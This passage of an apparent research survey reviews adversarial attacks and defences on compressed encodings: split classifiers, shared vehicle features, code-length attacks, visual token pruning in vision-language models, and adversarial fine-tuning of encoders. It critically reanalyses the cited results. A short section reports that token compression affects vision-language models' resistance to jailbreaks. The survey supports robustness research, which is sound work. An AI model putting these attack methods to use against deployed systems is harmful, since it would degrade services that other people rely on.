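| ResNet-152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.012 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

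Zhang and colleagues say that the encoding is always more robust than the input, but ResNet-152's first block ties with the input at a budget of 0.012. The tie probably reflects a ceiling effect, because attacks on both succeed almost every time. It also shows how much the encoding's apparent advantage depends on the budget. ResNet-152's third block resists more than half of the attacks at 0.003 but fewer than 2% at 0.015.

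Unlike the other blocks, the fifth has low success rates at every budget. Steinberg and Munro found that displacement grows from layer to layer, so the reason may be that a change made near the end has few layers left in which to grow. This explanation doesn't require information theory. Differences in the scale of the blocks' outputs may also contribute, and Zhang and colleagues did not correct for them.

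A fairer comparison would let the attacker on the channel move the encoding as far as each input attack does. The best latent perturbation would then do at least as well as the input attack, because it could copy the same displacement. The ImageNet results therefore show that a perturbation budget of the same numerical size has less effect when applied to the encoding than to the input. This is useful to know only if something limits the attacker to that budget.

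### Bottleneck width and compression method

Zhang and colleagues added a bottleneck to ResNet-152 and varied its number of channels to test how the encoding's dimension affects accuracy and robustness. With 12 channels, clean accuracy was 77.5%, close to the original network's 78.3%, and attacks on the encoding succeeded less often than in the original. Cutting the bottleneck to three channels lowered clean accuracy to 70.0% and often made the network easier to attack. The only attack that succeeded less often with three channels than with 12 was a momentum-based gradient attack at ε = 0.03, whose success rate fell from 79.5% to 75.0%.

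The test favored the narrow bottleneck, because with a quarter as many values and the same mean squared change, the attacker's total ℓ2 budget halves. Attack success rates still generally did not fall, which is good evidence against the idea that a smaller encoding is always safer. The result is weaker evidence for the theorem, which could have fit either a rise or a fall, because one term in its formula improves with compression, another worsens, and neither term's size is known in advance.

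A further test covered six ways of compressing the encoding. Four used a trained bottleneck, and the other two only reduced the number of bits, one by JPEG-style coding and the other by quantisation. Attacks on the encoding rarely succeeded against the systems with bottlenecks. Quantisation without a bottleneck barely affected one of the two attacks, which worked about equally well on the input and the encoding.

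Both attacks, Square Attack and Triangle Attack, are black-box searches. Zhang and colleagues left out gradient attacks because several of the compression methods hide the gradient, which would have made a simple gradient attack misleading. But black-box results can also make a system look more robust than it is. On VGG16's first block at ε = 0.015, Square Attack succeeded 22.1% of the time and PGD 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that such searches explore only a small part of the space. A straight-through estimator would have allowed a stronger test of the quantised systems, though even that test may not be strong enough.

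### Features shared between vehicles

Wang and colleagues found that the usual attack fell short when an attacking vehicle altered its encoding to make another vehicle miss real objects. This attack runs PGD from scratch for each moment of driving to lower the receiver's confidence at the objects' true positions. In three of the systems tested, the gradient of this objective was zero for more than 99% of the values in the attacker's message. PGD therefore changed only the few remaining values, and the receiver still detected the object from neighbouring positions.

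They instead trained a network in advance to produce a perturbation for the whole message in one pass. The score below is average precision, which measures how well the system finds objects without false alarms. Its maximum is 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack. All results are for ε = 1 in simulated driving.

| System | What the receiver gets | Search for each moment | Trained network |
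|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Continuous features | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| STAMP | Continuous features | 0.136 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling | Codebook indices | 0.800 | 0.709 |

On CodeFilling, searches adapted to get past the quantiser also levelled off at scores between 0.78 and 0.87, even with larger budgets. These searches changed 14% to 22% of the indices, while the trained network changed 73% to 89%. A quantised encoding can therefore look safer than it is, even when the attacker accounts for the missing gradient.

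The codebook did limit the damage. When Wang and colleagues removed the norm limit and let an attack choose the codes freely, the score was still 0.686. The receiving vehicle also has its own sensors, so a bad message does not control everything the vehicle detects. HEAL and CodeFilling were tested with the same types of sensor, but they are separately designed systems, so the codebook may not explain the whole difference between their scores. The trained network needed no labels or access to the receiver during the attack, but in this test Wang and colleagues had trained it on a system of the same type as the victim's.

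### Replacing the encoding

An attacker without a norm limit can send a different encoding altogether. Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025), in *AdVAR-DNN*, assume someone who has collected encodings from the network but does not know the model. The attacker trains a variational autoencoder on them, which compresses each encoding a second time into a short code. To attack, they mix the code of the intercepted encoding, c, with that of another one, c_t:

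(1 − α)c + αc_t

They decode the mixture and send the result to the server. At α = 0, the only change is that the encoding has passed through the autoencoder. At α = 1, the server receives a reconstruction of the other encoding. The table shows accuracy for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 82.2%.

| Layer where the network splits | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 50.1% | 42.5% |
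| 18 | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 78.0% | 0.0% |

Yousefi and colleagues conclude that deeper splits are more vulnerable, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The α = 0 column shows why the two claims need not conflict. At layer 12, the autoencoder reproduces the encoding so badly that accuracy collapses before the attack begins. At layer 20, the autoencoder lowers accuracy only a little, so most of the drop comes from the attack. The trend with depth reflects how well the attacker's autoencoder works, and is little evidence of how sensitive the head is to a small change.

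On MobileNet, another image classifier, re-encoding alone cut accuracy from 69.4% to between 2% and 15.5%, leaving very little for the attack to remove. The 42.5% accuracy at VGG19's layer 16 is hard to explain, since a full replacement should leave few correct answers among 100 classes.

Detection is the practical limit on this attacker. Yousefi and colleagues assume that the server may flag answers with low confidence. At layer 20, full replacement gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 98.8%, so that check would miss most of them. Yousefi and Debroy later trained a detector on clean encodings. It measures how well an autoencoder reproduces each encoding and how far the autoencoder's code for that encoding lies from the normal codes. It uses the median size and spread of the reconstruction errors to allow for bursts of noise.

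With α = 0.8 and severe noise, the detector's AUC on VGG19 was above 0.99 at layers 16 and 18 but only 0.56 at layer 20, barely better than guessing. There was no such decline at MobileNet's later layers. These results are optimistic because the attacker had no access to the detector. An attacker with access could search for encodings that pass it.

### Reading the encoding to attack the input

Intercepted encodings are useful even to an attacker who cannot change them. In *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) first recovered the features' original grid shape from how the transmitted values varied together. They then trained a substitute for the whole system to imitate the target's encodings and, where available, its answers. Finally, they ran an ordinary end-to-end attack on the substitute and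 submitted the altered images to the target.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, access to the encodings raised the attack's success rate from 61% to 96% in one comparison. Later splits generally helped the attacker. On house-number images at the same budget, success against a VGG16 target was 69% without the encodings. With them, it rose from 86% to 94% as the split moved from the first block to the third. A late split may therefore make small changes in transit less effective but make the encodings more useful to an eavesdropper attacking the input.

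The attack requires knowing which image produced which encoding, so eavesdropping on other people's traffic is not enough. Rossolini and colleagues describe a more plausible attacker, a legitimate user of the service who can record the encodings of their own images and wants to harm other users. Encrypting the link does not stop this attacker. Encodings can also expose private data. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct input images from intercepted features after training on fewer than 4,096 image-feature pairs.

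## Whether compression protects or exposes a model

The main argument for compression as a defence is that an encoder that keeps only what a task needs should discard most of an adversarial change along with other unneeded detail. Lu and colleagues note that compressing an image can protect a model because it removes high-frequency noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel. They also warn that such defences can weaken once the attacker adapts.

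Compression can weaken random noise without weakening the worst change an attacker can make. Suppose an encoder replaces each block of 16 pixel values with their average, which reduces the data to a sixteenth of its size. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the changes largely cancel and the average typically moves by ε/√16, or ε/4. An attacker who knows the encoder and has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, meaning each value can change by up to ε, can move all 16 values in the same direction and shift the average by the full ε.

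### Shallow and deep bottlenecks

*Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary ResNet classifiers with two compressed versions. The shallow version, which follows the FrankenSplit design, replaces the first layers with a small encoder of 100,000 to 150,000 parameters that learns to reproduce those layers' output. The deep version has its bottleneck just before the last layer and learns from the labels. For both versions, training also penalises the number of bits in the encoding.

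The researchers lowered the bitrate as far as they could without losing accuracy. On the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, the shallow bottleneck needed about 581 bits per image and the deep one about 32. A raw image takes 24,576 bits, and naming one of ten classes takes 3.3.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost under four end-to-end attacks. The elastic-net attack resembles the Carlini–Wagner attack but favours changing fewer pixels. The saliency-map attack makes large changes to the most influential pixels. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64×64 pixels.

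| Attack | CIFAR-10, no bottleneck | CIFAR-10, shallow | CIFAR-10, deep | ImageNet64, no bottleneck | ImageNet64, shallow | ImageNet64, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Elastic-net | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 32.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 34.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Saliency-map | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 | 34.5 | 10.1 | 5.5 |

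Both bottlenecks reduced the accuracy loss in every case. Across three sizes of ResNet and three datasets, the deep bottleneck lost less than the shallow one in 35 of 36 comparisons. Furutanpey and colleagues give the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 85.25%, but a network can't lose 88.9 points from that level, so one figure needs correcting. The network without a bottleneck probably started from a higher accuracy.

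They argue that depth helps because more layers give the network more chances to discard irrelevant detail, and because an encoder trained for a single task keeps less that an attacker could exploit. The experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of compression, since the deep bottleneck on CIFAR-10 also sends about 18 times fewer bits. At 32 bits, it transmits little more than the predicted class. It is also of little use in split computing, because the device would have to run nearly the whole network.

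### Whether the label attacks suited the bottlenecks

Furutanpey and colleagues took their label attacks from a standard software library and treated adapting attacks to such systems as out of scope. Their results show one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe, a single-step attack doing more harm than an iterative one. On CIFAR-10, the single-step fast gradient sign method did five to six times as much harm as the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack when the model had a bottleneck, but less harm when it did not.

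This result doesn't prove that the gradients were misleading, because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. The fast gradient sign method altered nearly every pixel and made larger changes overall. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, and the bottleneck may have removed changes of that size. The gradient also can't have been zero everywhere, because the fast gradient sign method would then have left the images unchanged.

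Still, the shallow version lost 43 points to a single crude step, so a loss of 7.2 points greatly overstates its robustness to changes of that size. The fast gradient sign method gives a more informative comparison because every network faces the same kind of fixed step. The bottlenecks do help under this attack, but much less than the Carlini–Wagner figures suggest. PGD with the same budget and a gradient suited to the quantiser would probably have reduced the benefit further.

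### A targeted encoding attack on the deep bottleneck

Furutanpey and colleagues also used the attack of Tabacof and colleagues, which pulls an encoding towards that of a target image. They used the digit 1 as the target and counted how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images each network classified as 1 after the attack.

| Network | Accuracy, no bottleneck | Accuracy, deep bottleneck | Answers of "1", no bottleneck | Answers of "1", deep bottleneck |
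|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.6% | 52.3% | 927 | 1,802 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 72.7% | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 448 | 1,641 |

They conclude that the bottleneck gives the attacker a new target, because all three networks classified more images as "1" with it than without it. But they assume that the ten digits are equally common in the test set, which would give 1,000 ones, when there are actually 1,135. ResNet-50 classified 1,126 images as "1", slightly fewer than a perfect classifier would on clean images, so its count is no evidence that the attack turned other digits into ones.

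The other two networks did label some other digits as ones. ResNet-18 answered "1" 667 more times than there are ones, so the attack redirected at least 667 of the 8,865 other digits, or 7.5%. Even if every answer of "1" was wrong, the share would be only 20%, whereas Sabour and colleagues got the guide's label for 95% of their altered images. Most of ResNet-18's 4,774 errors were answers other than "1".

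The loss of accuracy only weakly supports the idea that compression creates a new target. Under attack, accuracy with the deep bottleneck was nine points lower than without it for ResNet-18 and four points lower for ResNet-50, but slightly higher for ResNet-101. The networks without a bottleneck also lost a great deal of accuracy. Furutanpey and colleagues did not report this attack on the shallow bottleneck, which is the version a phone or sensor would use.

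The experiments show that the choice of attack can reverse which of two networks is more robust. ResNet-18 with a deep bottleneck lost far less accuracy than the ordinary version under all four label attacks, but it lost more under the encoding attack. The two tests used different datasets, so part of the reversal may come from the data.

### Attacks on code length

An attacker can also leave the answer alone and make the encoding expensive to send. Entropy coding gives unlikely codes long bit strings, so the attacker looks for a small change that makes the encoding improbable:

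maximise −log₂ P(E(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

P is the probability that the entropy model, which predicts how common each code is, assigns to the encoding. Lowering P from 1/1,024 to 1/4,096 adds two bits. Like other encoding attacks, this one needs no label, but its objective is the length of the code rather than the distance the encoding moves. It works only on variable-length codes. A tokenizer with a fixed number of equally long tokens, such as TiTok, sends the same number of bits whatever the attacker does, unless a later step compresses the tokens further.

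In *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks*, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on split classifiers of the type that Matsubara and colleagues designed, using PGD with ℓ∞ budgets on ImageNet. A clean image took 9.62 kilobytes on average. The last two columns show the results for attacked images that were first smoothed, as described below.

| Budget | Data size | Increase over clean | Accuracy | Data size after smoothing | Accuracy after smoothing |
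|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12.35 KB | 28% | 73.3% | 8.76 KB | 70.8% |
| 4/255 | 14.11 KB | 47% | 71.3% | 9.55 KB | 70.2% |
| 8/255 | 16.15 KB | 68% | 65.6% | 11.02 KB | 67.2% |
| 16/255 | 18.79 KB | 95% | 52.1% | 13.44 KB | 59.9% |

The data size nearly doubled only at 16/255, where accuracy was also much lower. At 4/255, an attacker could increase the data size by almost half with little effect on the labels. Longer transmissions delay the answer and can take up bandwidth that other users of the channel need.

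At 4/255, the device sends an extra 4.5 kilobytes, most of it detail that has little effect on the classifier's output. The code would not grow if the encoder discarded the perturbation, so these results count against the simplest argument that compression protects a model. Any protection comes from the layers after the encoder.

### What code length and accuracy depend on

Zhang and colleagues compared the code-length attack with an ordinary attack on accuracy, with equally large random noise as the baseline. At a perturbation size of 4/255, averaged over three networks, the code-length attack increased the data size by 35% and lowered accuracy by about two points. The accuracy attack lowered accuracy by 43 points and increased the data size by 7%.

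Ordinary image damage showed a similar mismatch between data size and accuracy. Shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, increased the data size by 65% at its highest severity, while defocus blur reduced it by 53% and low contrast by 67%. All three lowered accuracy considerably, so a drop in data size does not mean the classifier is safe.

The researchers conclude that the entropy model and the classifier rely on different features. Maps of where the bits go closely matched maps of where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, such as at edges and in textures. The encoder on the device consists only of early layers, which mostly capture this kind of fine detail. The code-length attack added bits mainly to the background, where the clean image needed few, while the accuracy attack concentrated on the object.

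The comparison shows that the steepest way to lengthen the code differs from the steepest way to change the label, but not that the two sets of features are separate. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the change that moved the encoding furthest had no effect on a head that used only the other coordinate, but many intermediate changes both moved the encoding and affected the head. An attack designed to lengthen the code and change the label at once would test how far the features overlap, but Zhang and colleagues did not report one.

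Their defence smooths the image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels. It smooths more where the entropy model predicts few bits, which is usually the background. With a perturbation of 2/255, the smoothed image took 9% less data than a clean image, but the smoothing lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. At 16/255, it still took 40% more data than a clean image.

They also tried two attacks adapted to the defence at 4/255, one limited to low frequencies and one aimed at the object. They report that smoothing cut the data by about 68% in both cases. The 68% is probably the share that remained, because 68% of 14.1 kilobytes is about 9.6 kilobytes, close to the result for the original attack. Neither attack computed gradients through the smoothing step, though doing so would have been a harder test of the defence.

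### Learned codecs at different bitrates

Learned image codecs let researchers vary the amount of compression within one design. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026) attacked ten types of codec to either spoil the decoded picture or increase the file size. To judge picture quality, they compared the clean image with the attacked one, both before compression and after decoding. If the difference is larger after decoding, the codec has amplified the attack.

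Within each family of codecs, the versions with the strongest compression were the most robust. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that these versions keep the coarse structure of the picture and blur away part of the perturbation, which is the original argument for protection. But these versions usually had fewer parameters too, and larger models tended to be more vulnerable across all the codecs (rank correlation 0.72), so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of bitrate. It also measures picture quality, but Loughzali and colleagues showed that a decoded picture can stay almost the same while a head that reads the encoding fails.

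The MBT-2018 codecs were among the most resistant to attacks on image quality and the most vulnerable to attacks on bitrate, and therefore file size. Their entropy model predicts each code partly from codes already decoded. Lu and colleagues describe a recurring trade-off in which such dependencies save bits on ordinary images but make the codec more sensitive to unusual ones.

The split classifiers of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. At 8/255, the code-length attack produced 47% more data than random noise of the same size when the classifier used a more advanced entropy model, and 22% more when it used a simple one. Percentages can exaggerate the difference because the advanced model's output is smaller to begin with. Mild Gaussian noise increased the advanced model's output by 24% and the simple model's by 13%, but the advanced model still sent less data, at 11.96 kilobytes compared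 with 13.19.

### Dropping visual tokens

Vision-language models offer a third way to compress, which is to discard whole tokens. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 vectors, and the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of their number. Many systems therefore remove or merge image tokens while the model is running, usually without retraining it. A common method works as follows:

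1. Pass all the image tokens and the user's question through the first layers of the language model.
2. Score each image token by how much attention the text pays to it.
3. Keep the highest-scoring share, such as 20%, and drop the rest from all later layers.

At 20% retention, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 116 of its 576 tokens. The cut-off creates another boundary at which a small change can have a large effect. If two tokens score 0.30 and 0.29 and only one place remains, a shift of 0.02 in either score can swap them, and the model loses the first token, which an uncompressed model would still have.

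In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to images from POPE, the test for imagined objects. They applied compression at the second layer of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and varied the share of tokens kept from 100% to 10%. The fewer tokens the models kept, the more accuracy they lost to the same noise. With noise limited to 32/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.5% without compression and from 88.4% to 79.1% when it kept 20% of the tokens.

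When the model was run on the noisy images again but made to keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean images, most of the lost accuracy returned. This is good evidence that the harm came from choosing the wrong tokens, since the tokens were as noisy as before.

The effect depends on the compression method. The figures above are for FastV, which selects tokens once. With SparseVLM, which compresses at several layers and merges some of the tokens it removes, noise reduced accuracy by almost the same proportion with and without compression in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-VL on POPE, the loss was clearly larger with compression.

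### The Compression-Aware Attack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) to cause errors only when compression is on. The attack changes parts of the image that the model treats as unimportant, so that their tokens displace the useful ones during compression. Without compression, all tokens remain, so later layers can still use the useful ones. The attacker knows the model, the question and the compression settings, and may change each pixel by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

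The table shows accuracy on POPE with FastV. The columns for all tokens give the accuracy on the same attacked images without compression.

| Tokens kept | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | LLaVA, attacked, all tokens | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | Qwen2.5-VL, attacked | Qwen2.5-VL, attacked, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 37.9% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 56.2% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 29.4% | 85.8% |
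| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% | 22.2% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 6.1% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 96.5% | 78.5% | 10.8% | 91.1% |

Averaged over models, datasets and compression methods, the attack removed 56.6% of the compressed models' accuracy when 20% of the tokens were kept, compared with 8.0% of the uncompressed models' accuracy. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had merely lost the evidence would be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common. An accuracy of 6% suggests either that most of the questions had the same correct answer or that the altered tokens pushed the model toward wrong answers.

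The uncompressed models that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe as robust are robust only to random noise and to CAA, an attack that deliberately spares them. An ordinary attack on the uncompressed LLaVA reduced its accuracy on POPE from 97.8% to 12.1%. The same images reduced the compressed version's accuracy to 12.7%, while CAA reduced it only to 36.3%. In 12 of 18 tests with FastV and SparseVLM, the ordinary attack left the compressed model less accurate than CAA did. An attacker who only wants wrong answers can therefore often do better with an ordinary attack, and the added danger is mainly that tests without compression would miss the failures.

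A version of CAA for attackers without access to the target produced an average gap of 30 percentage points between the accuracy retained with and without compression. The change to the input is no longer small, because this version adds a border that makes up about 30% of the enlarged image and whose pixels can take any value.

### CAGE and the paired test

CAA requires the language model as well as the image encoder. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with attacks on the encoder alone. These attacks usually spread distortion over all the image tokens, but a compressed model keeps only some of them. If it keeps 116 of 576 tokens and the distortion is even, it discards four fifths of the distortion along with the other tokens. The researchers argue that testing with these attacks makes compressed models look more robust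 than they are.

The CAGE attack concentrates distortion on tokens likely to survive compression and makes the model more likely to keep the most distorted ones. The attacker does not need to know the compression method or how many tokens will remain. The aim is to harm the compressed model as much as possible, whether or not the uncompressed model fails too.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, compared CAGE and CAA in a test that separates the two kinds of failure. They started from questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly both with and without compression. A failure counts as compression-specific if, after the attack, the model still answers correctly with all tokens but incorrectly with fewer. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, four compression methods and four token counts, with a budget of 4/255 for the attacks on the encoder. They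 also tested VEAttack, the encoding attack of Mei and colleagues, and a new attack called CIRA, which reorders the tokens but is designed to preserve the content of those it displaces.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Failures with all tokens | Compression-specific failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | Image encoder | 45.95% | 5.49% |
| CAGE | Image encoder | 50.20% | 5.92% |
| CAA | Encoder, language model and question | 3.32% | 3.24% |
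| CIRA | Image encoder | 6.92% | 20.35% |

The last column understates the effect of compression under CAGE and VEAttack, because compression cannot turn an answer wrong if it is already wrong with all tokens. Among the answers that stayed right with all tokens, compression turned roughly 12% wrong under CAGE and 10% under VEAttack, compared with 22% under CIRA and 3% under CAA. CAGE thus had a small advantage over VEAttack, which ignores compression.

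CAA's low figure contrasts sharply with its results at 32/255. Its average rate was about 3% even with FastV, the method it was mainly built for. Without the part that reorders tokens, CIRA still caused 3.7% compression-specific failures in a test with VisionZip, one of the compression methods. Some answers evidently change under compression after almost any disturbance, and CAA did no better than such a disturbance in this test.

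CIRA's average rate rose from 12.0% with 192 tokens to 28.8% with 32. The noise experiments also showed that dropping more tokens makes a model more fragile, but CIRA changes the image much less. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another attack that needs only the image encoder. Like CIRA, it is designed to disturb the token selection and preserve the tokens' content.

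Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the choice of tokens causes the failures. They took attacked images that failed only after compression and, without changing the encodings, swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for dropped ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the answers, while swaps chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0%. The second method can't serve as a defence, because a real system doesn't know the right answer, but its results showed that much of the needed information was still in the encoding before compression removed it.

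### Compression that makes a model safer

Dropping tokens can also help. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) remove the image tokens furthest from the features the language model uses for text. They found that this made models more resistant to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safety training) and less likely to describe things that are not in the image. They attribute this to the removed tokens being unlike anything the language model can interpret reliably.

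Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, found that the more tokens most methods dropped, the less safe the models became. Query-based compression, which condenses the image into a small number of new tokens, made models safer, even at a reduction of 99.8%. Safety here concerns harmful outputs, so these results do not contradict the findings on wrong answers. A model that takes in less of an image may be harder to manipulate into a harmful reply but worse at describing the image.

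Robustness to random noise also depends in large part on how the system selects its tokens. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher et al., 2026) combines clustering with a step that removes noise from the tokens. With only 16 tokens left and extreme noise, this method performed up to 20% better than others that select tokens by attention or diversity.

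Adaptive attacks are harder to defend against than noise. Li and colleagues tried to stabilise token selection by ranking the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the image and keeping those with the best average rank. With VisionZip, this cut the rate of compression-specific failures caused by CIRA from 18.2% to 3.4%. When they adapted the attack to all four copies, the rate rose to 12.7%, compared with 17.0% for the same attack without the defence.

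## Training encoders to resist displacement

Unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning takes an encoder that already works and uses the encoding attack to train it further, without labels. At each step, a search finds the small change to an image that moves its encoding furthest, and the encoder learns to return the original encoding for the altered image.

### The training objective

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed this method for CLIP's image encoder and called it FARE. Let E₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and E the copy in training. Training minimises the sum, over all training images, of

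L(x) = max ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Run E₀ on the clean images and store the encodings.
2. Run ten steps of PGD to find the δ that moves E(x + δ) furthest from the stored encoding.
3. Adjust the weights of E to reduce that distance.

Using E₀(x) as the target prevents a trivial solution. If the target were E(x), an encoder that gave every image the same encoding would have a loss of zero.

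The fixed target also lets the heads work without retraining. The budget includes δ = 0, so the clean encoding can move at most √L(x) from E₀(x). If √L(x) is smaller than the head's margin at E₀(x), the head gives its original answer for the clean image and for every altered image within the budget. Training does not guarantee this for any particular image, because it lowers the average loss and PGD only approximates the maximum.

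Schlarmann and colleagues proved that, for heads that use cosine similarity, the similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖ / ‖E₀(x)‖. If an encoding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

The table compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that uses ImageNet labels to train CLIP as a classifier on attacked images. The results are for versions trained at 4/255, with end-to-end attacks at the same budget. The caption scores are for LLaVA-1.5 with its language model unchanged.

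| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, where it had labels, but it made the encodings worse for other uses. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute this to TeCoA's loss, which uses only the names of the ImageNet classes and does not depend on the length of the encoding, although LLaVA's language model uses that length.

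FARE preserves some encodings better than others. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Training on ImageNet photographs keeps the encodings of similar photographs near their original positions but does not guarantee this for very different images.

Training FARE took two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Its loss covered only the class token, although LLaVA reads the patch tokens, and Mei and colleagues found that attacks on those do more damage. The caption scores show that the patch tokens still gained much of the protection. In early experiments, including all the tokens in the loss took more computation and brought no improvement.

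### Why training the head is not enough

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) applied FARE to four world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change in response to its actions. These models have an encoder followed by a predictor, which takes the place of the head. If an attacker can give two different scenes the same encoding, the predictor cannot tell them apart, no matter how the developer trained it.

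The experiments supported this argument. Training the predictor on a mixture of clean and attacked data improved planning under attack little or not at all, and it made planning on clean images worse. Fine-tuning the encoder restored planning almost completely in the two models tested. In a third model, an attack that pulled one scene's encoding towards another's made the model rank the wrong plan higher in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Fine-tuning the encoder reduced this to 7% to 15%.

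Most of these attacks closely resemble the one used in training. A harder test was an attack through the predictor, designed to reverse the effect of every action. Fine-tuning stopped it almost entirely in the two planning models but only partly in Cosmos 3, a large model trained on real robot data. Rathbun and colleagues did not report an attack that optimised directly for a failed plan.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a variant for robots that follow written instructions. The variant adds a separate loss term to keep the encodings of clean inputs from shifting, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

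### Results for image tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues extended the method to TiTok and UniTok by summing the squared distances over all the pre-quantisation vectors. They trained only the encoder, for one pass over ImageNet, and kept the codebook and everything after it frozen. Quantisation should help because a vector only has to return to its original cell, not its exact position.

The table shows UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet.

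| Training budget | Clean | Encoding attack, 2/255 | End-to-end, 2/255 | Encoding attack, 4/255 | End-to-end, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 66.3% | 31.9% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 61.7% | 40.3% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 53.0% | 36.5% | 53.0% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 44.2% | 32.1% | 44.2% | 23.6% |

The original tokenizer got every image wrong under either attack, so training brought a real gain, but testing with the encoding attack greatly overstates it. At 2/255, the version trained at 4/255 lost less than one percentage point under the encoding attack and 35 points under the end-to-end attack. That version performed best under the encoding attack at this strength, while the version trained at 8/255 performed best under the end-to-end attack.

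One reason is that training reduces displacement, which the encoding attack is designed to increase. An end-to-end attack can still direct the remaining displacement toward the nearest decision boundary.

The encoding attack also seems to have searched badly on the fine-tuned tokenizers. On FuseLIP-B with a tokenizer trained at 4/255, it changed none of the 128 tokens at a budget of 2/255. At the same budget, the end-to-end attack lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 91.8% to 63.6%, which is impossible without changing tokens, so the encoding attack missed perturbations that would have changed them. The search may have stalled near the clean image, where displacement has no gradient, although the same method worked on the original tokenizers.

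A stalled search would also explain why UniTok's accuracy under the encoding attack is often the same at 2/255 and 4/255. Where accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the attacked and clean tests probably used different images.

### Clean accuracy, other tasks and cost

Training at a larger budget reduces clean accuracy more. The next table shows results averaged over three classification datasets for UniTok, two classification and two retrieval datasets for FuseLIP-B, and three sets of questions for UniTok with its language model. The attacks are end-to-end at 4/255.

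| Training budget | UniTok, clean | UniTok, attacked | FuseLIP-B, clean | FuseLIP-B, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 0.6% | 66.9% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 36.0% | 74.6% | 27.0% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 38.3% | 59.1% | 39.4% |
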